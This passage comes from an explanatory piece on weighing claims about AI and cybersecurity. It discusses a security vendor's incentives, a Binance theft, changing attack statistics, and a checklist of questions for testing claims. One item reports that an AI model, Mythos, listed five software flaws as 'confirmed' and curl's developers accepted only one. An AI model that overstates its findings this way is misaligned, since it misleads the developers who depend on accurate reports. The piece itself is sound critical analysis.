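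Segal's company sells protection for people who talk to strangers on Zoom, WhatsApp and similar services, and for the AI systems that employees use. Drawing attention to the victim's AI tool and to fake interviews helps his business, but saying that the attackers needed no AI of their own does not, because The Jerusalem Post had earlier explained the need for Cyvore's product partly by the help that language models give attackers. His practical advice goes most against his interest. He said that anyone offering a reliable way to spot a fake interview was guessing, that "the useful advice is not detection at all", and that engineers should run strangers' code on a disposable virtual machine, a free simulated computer that they can delete afterwards.

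That makes his analysis of the theft fairly persuasive, and readers can check most of it against Binance's account. But it shows only that the thieves could have managed without AI, and they may still have used it, for instance to write the recruiter's messages. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told the Oxford Union that AI was aiding attackers. He may be right about the industry, but a founder has reason to blame AI rather than reused passwords.

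Segal deserves less trust when he gives totals. When his company launched in 2025, he said criminals had been making 34 billion attacks a day, according to CTech's *Cyvore emerges from stealth to secure digital workspaces*. About a year later he put the figure at 15 billion, although he was describing a growing threat. Such numbers, like the Pentagon's counts of "probes", depend on what the speaker counts as an attack.

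### Questions to put to a claim about AI

- What did the original speaker say? Senator Warner's account of the Mythos test went further than the officials' own, and social media posts went further still.
- Would this person have said the same if the claim were false? Schiffer linked the Binance theft to AI before the public knew how it had happened, so his warning could hardly have depended on the facts of the case.
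- Has anyone with different interests checked it? When curl's developers examined five flaws that Mythos had listed as "confirmed", they accepted one.
- Which part of the claim does the speaker know about? Matt Tait could explain why today's best models need specialised machines, but that knowledge does not tell him how small a capable model will be in five years.
- Do the people who agree have evidence of their own? Reporters who traced the figure of $250 billion a year for stolen American secrets found only organisations citing one another.
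- Does the advice lead to the speaker's product? Segal recommended a free precaution that would make his own company's software less necessary.
- If the claim is reassuring, who has to do what for it to hold? Established controls could have protected the freezers in French supermarkets, but many owners had not applied them.
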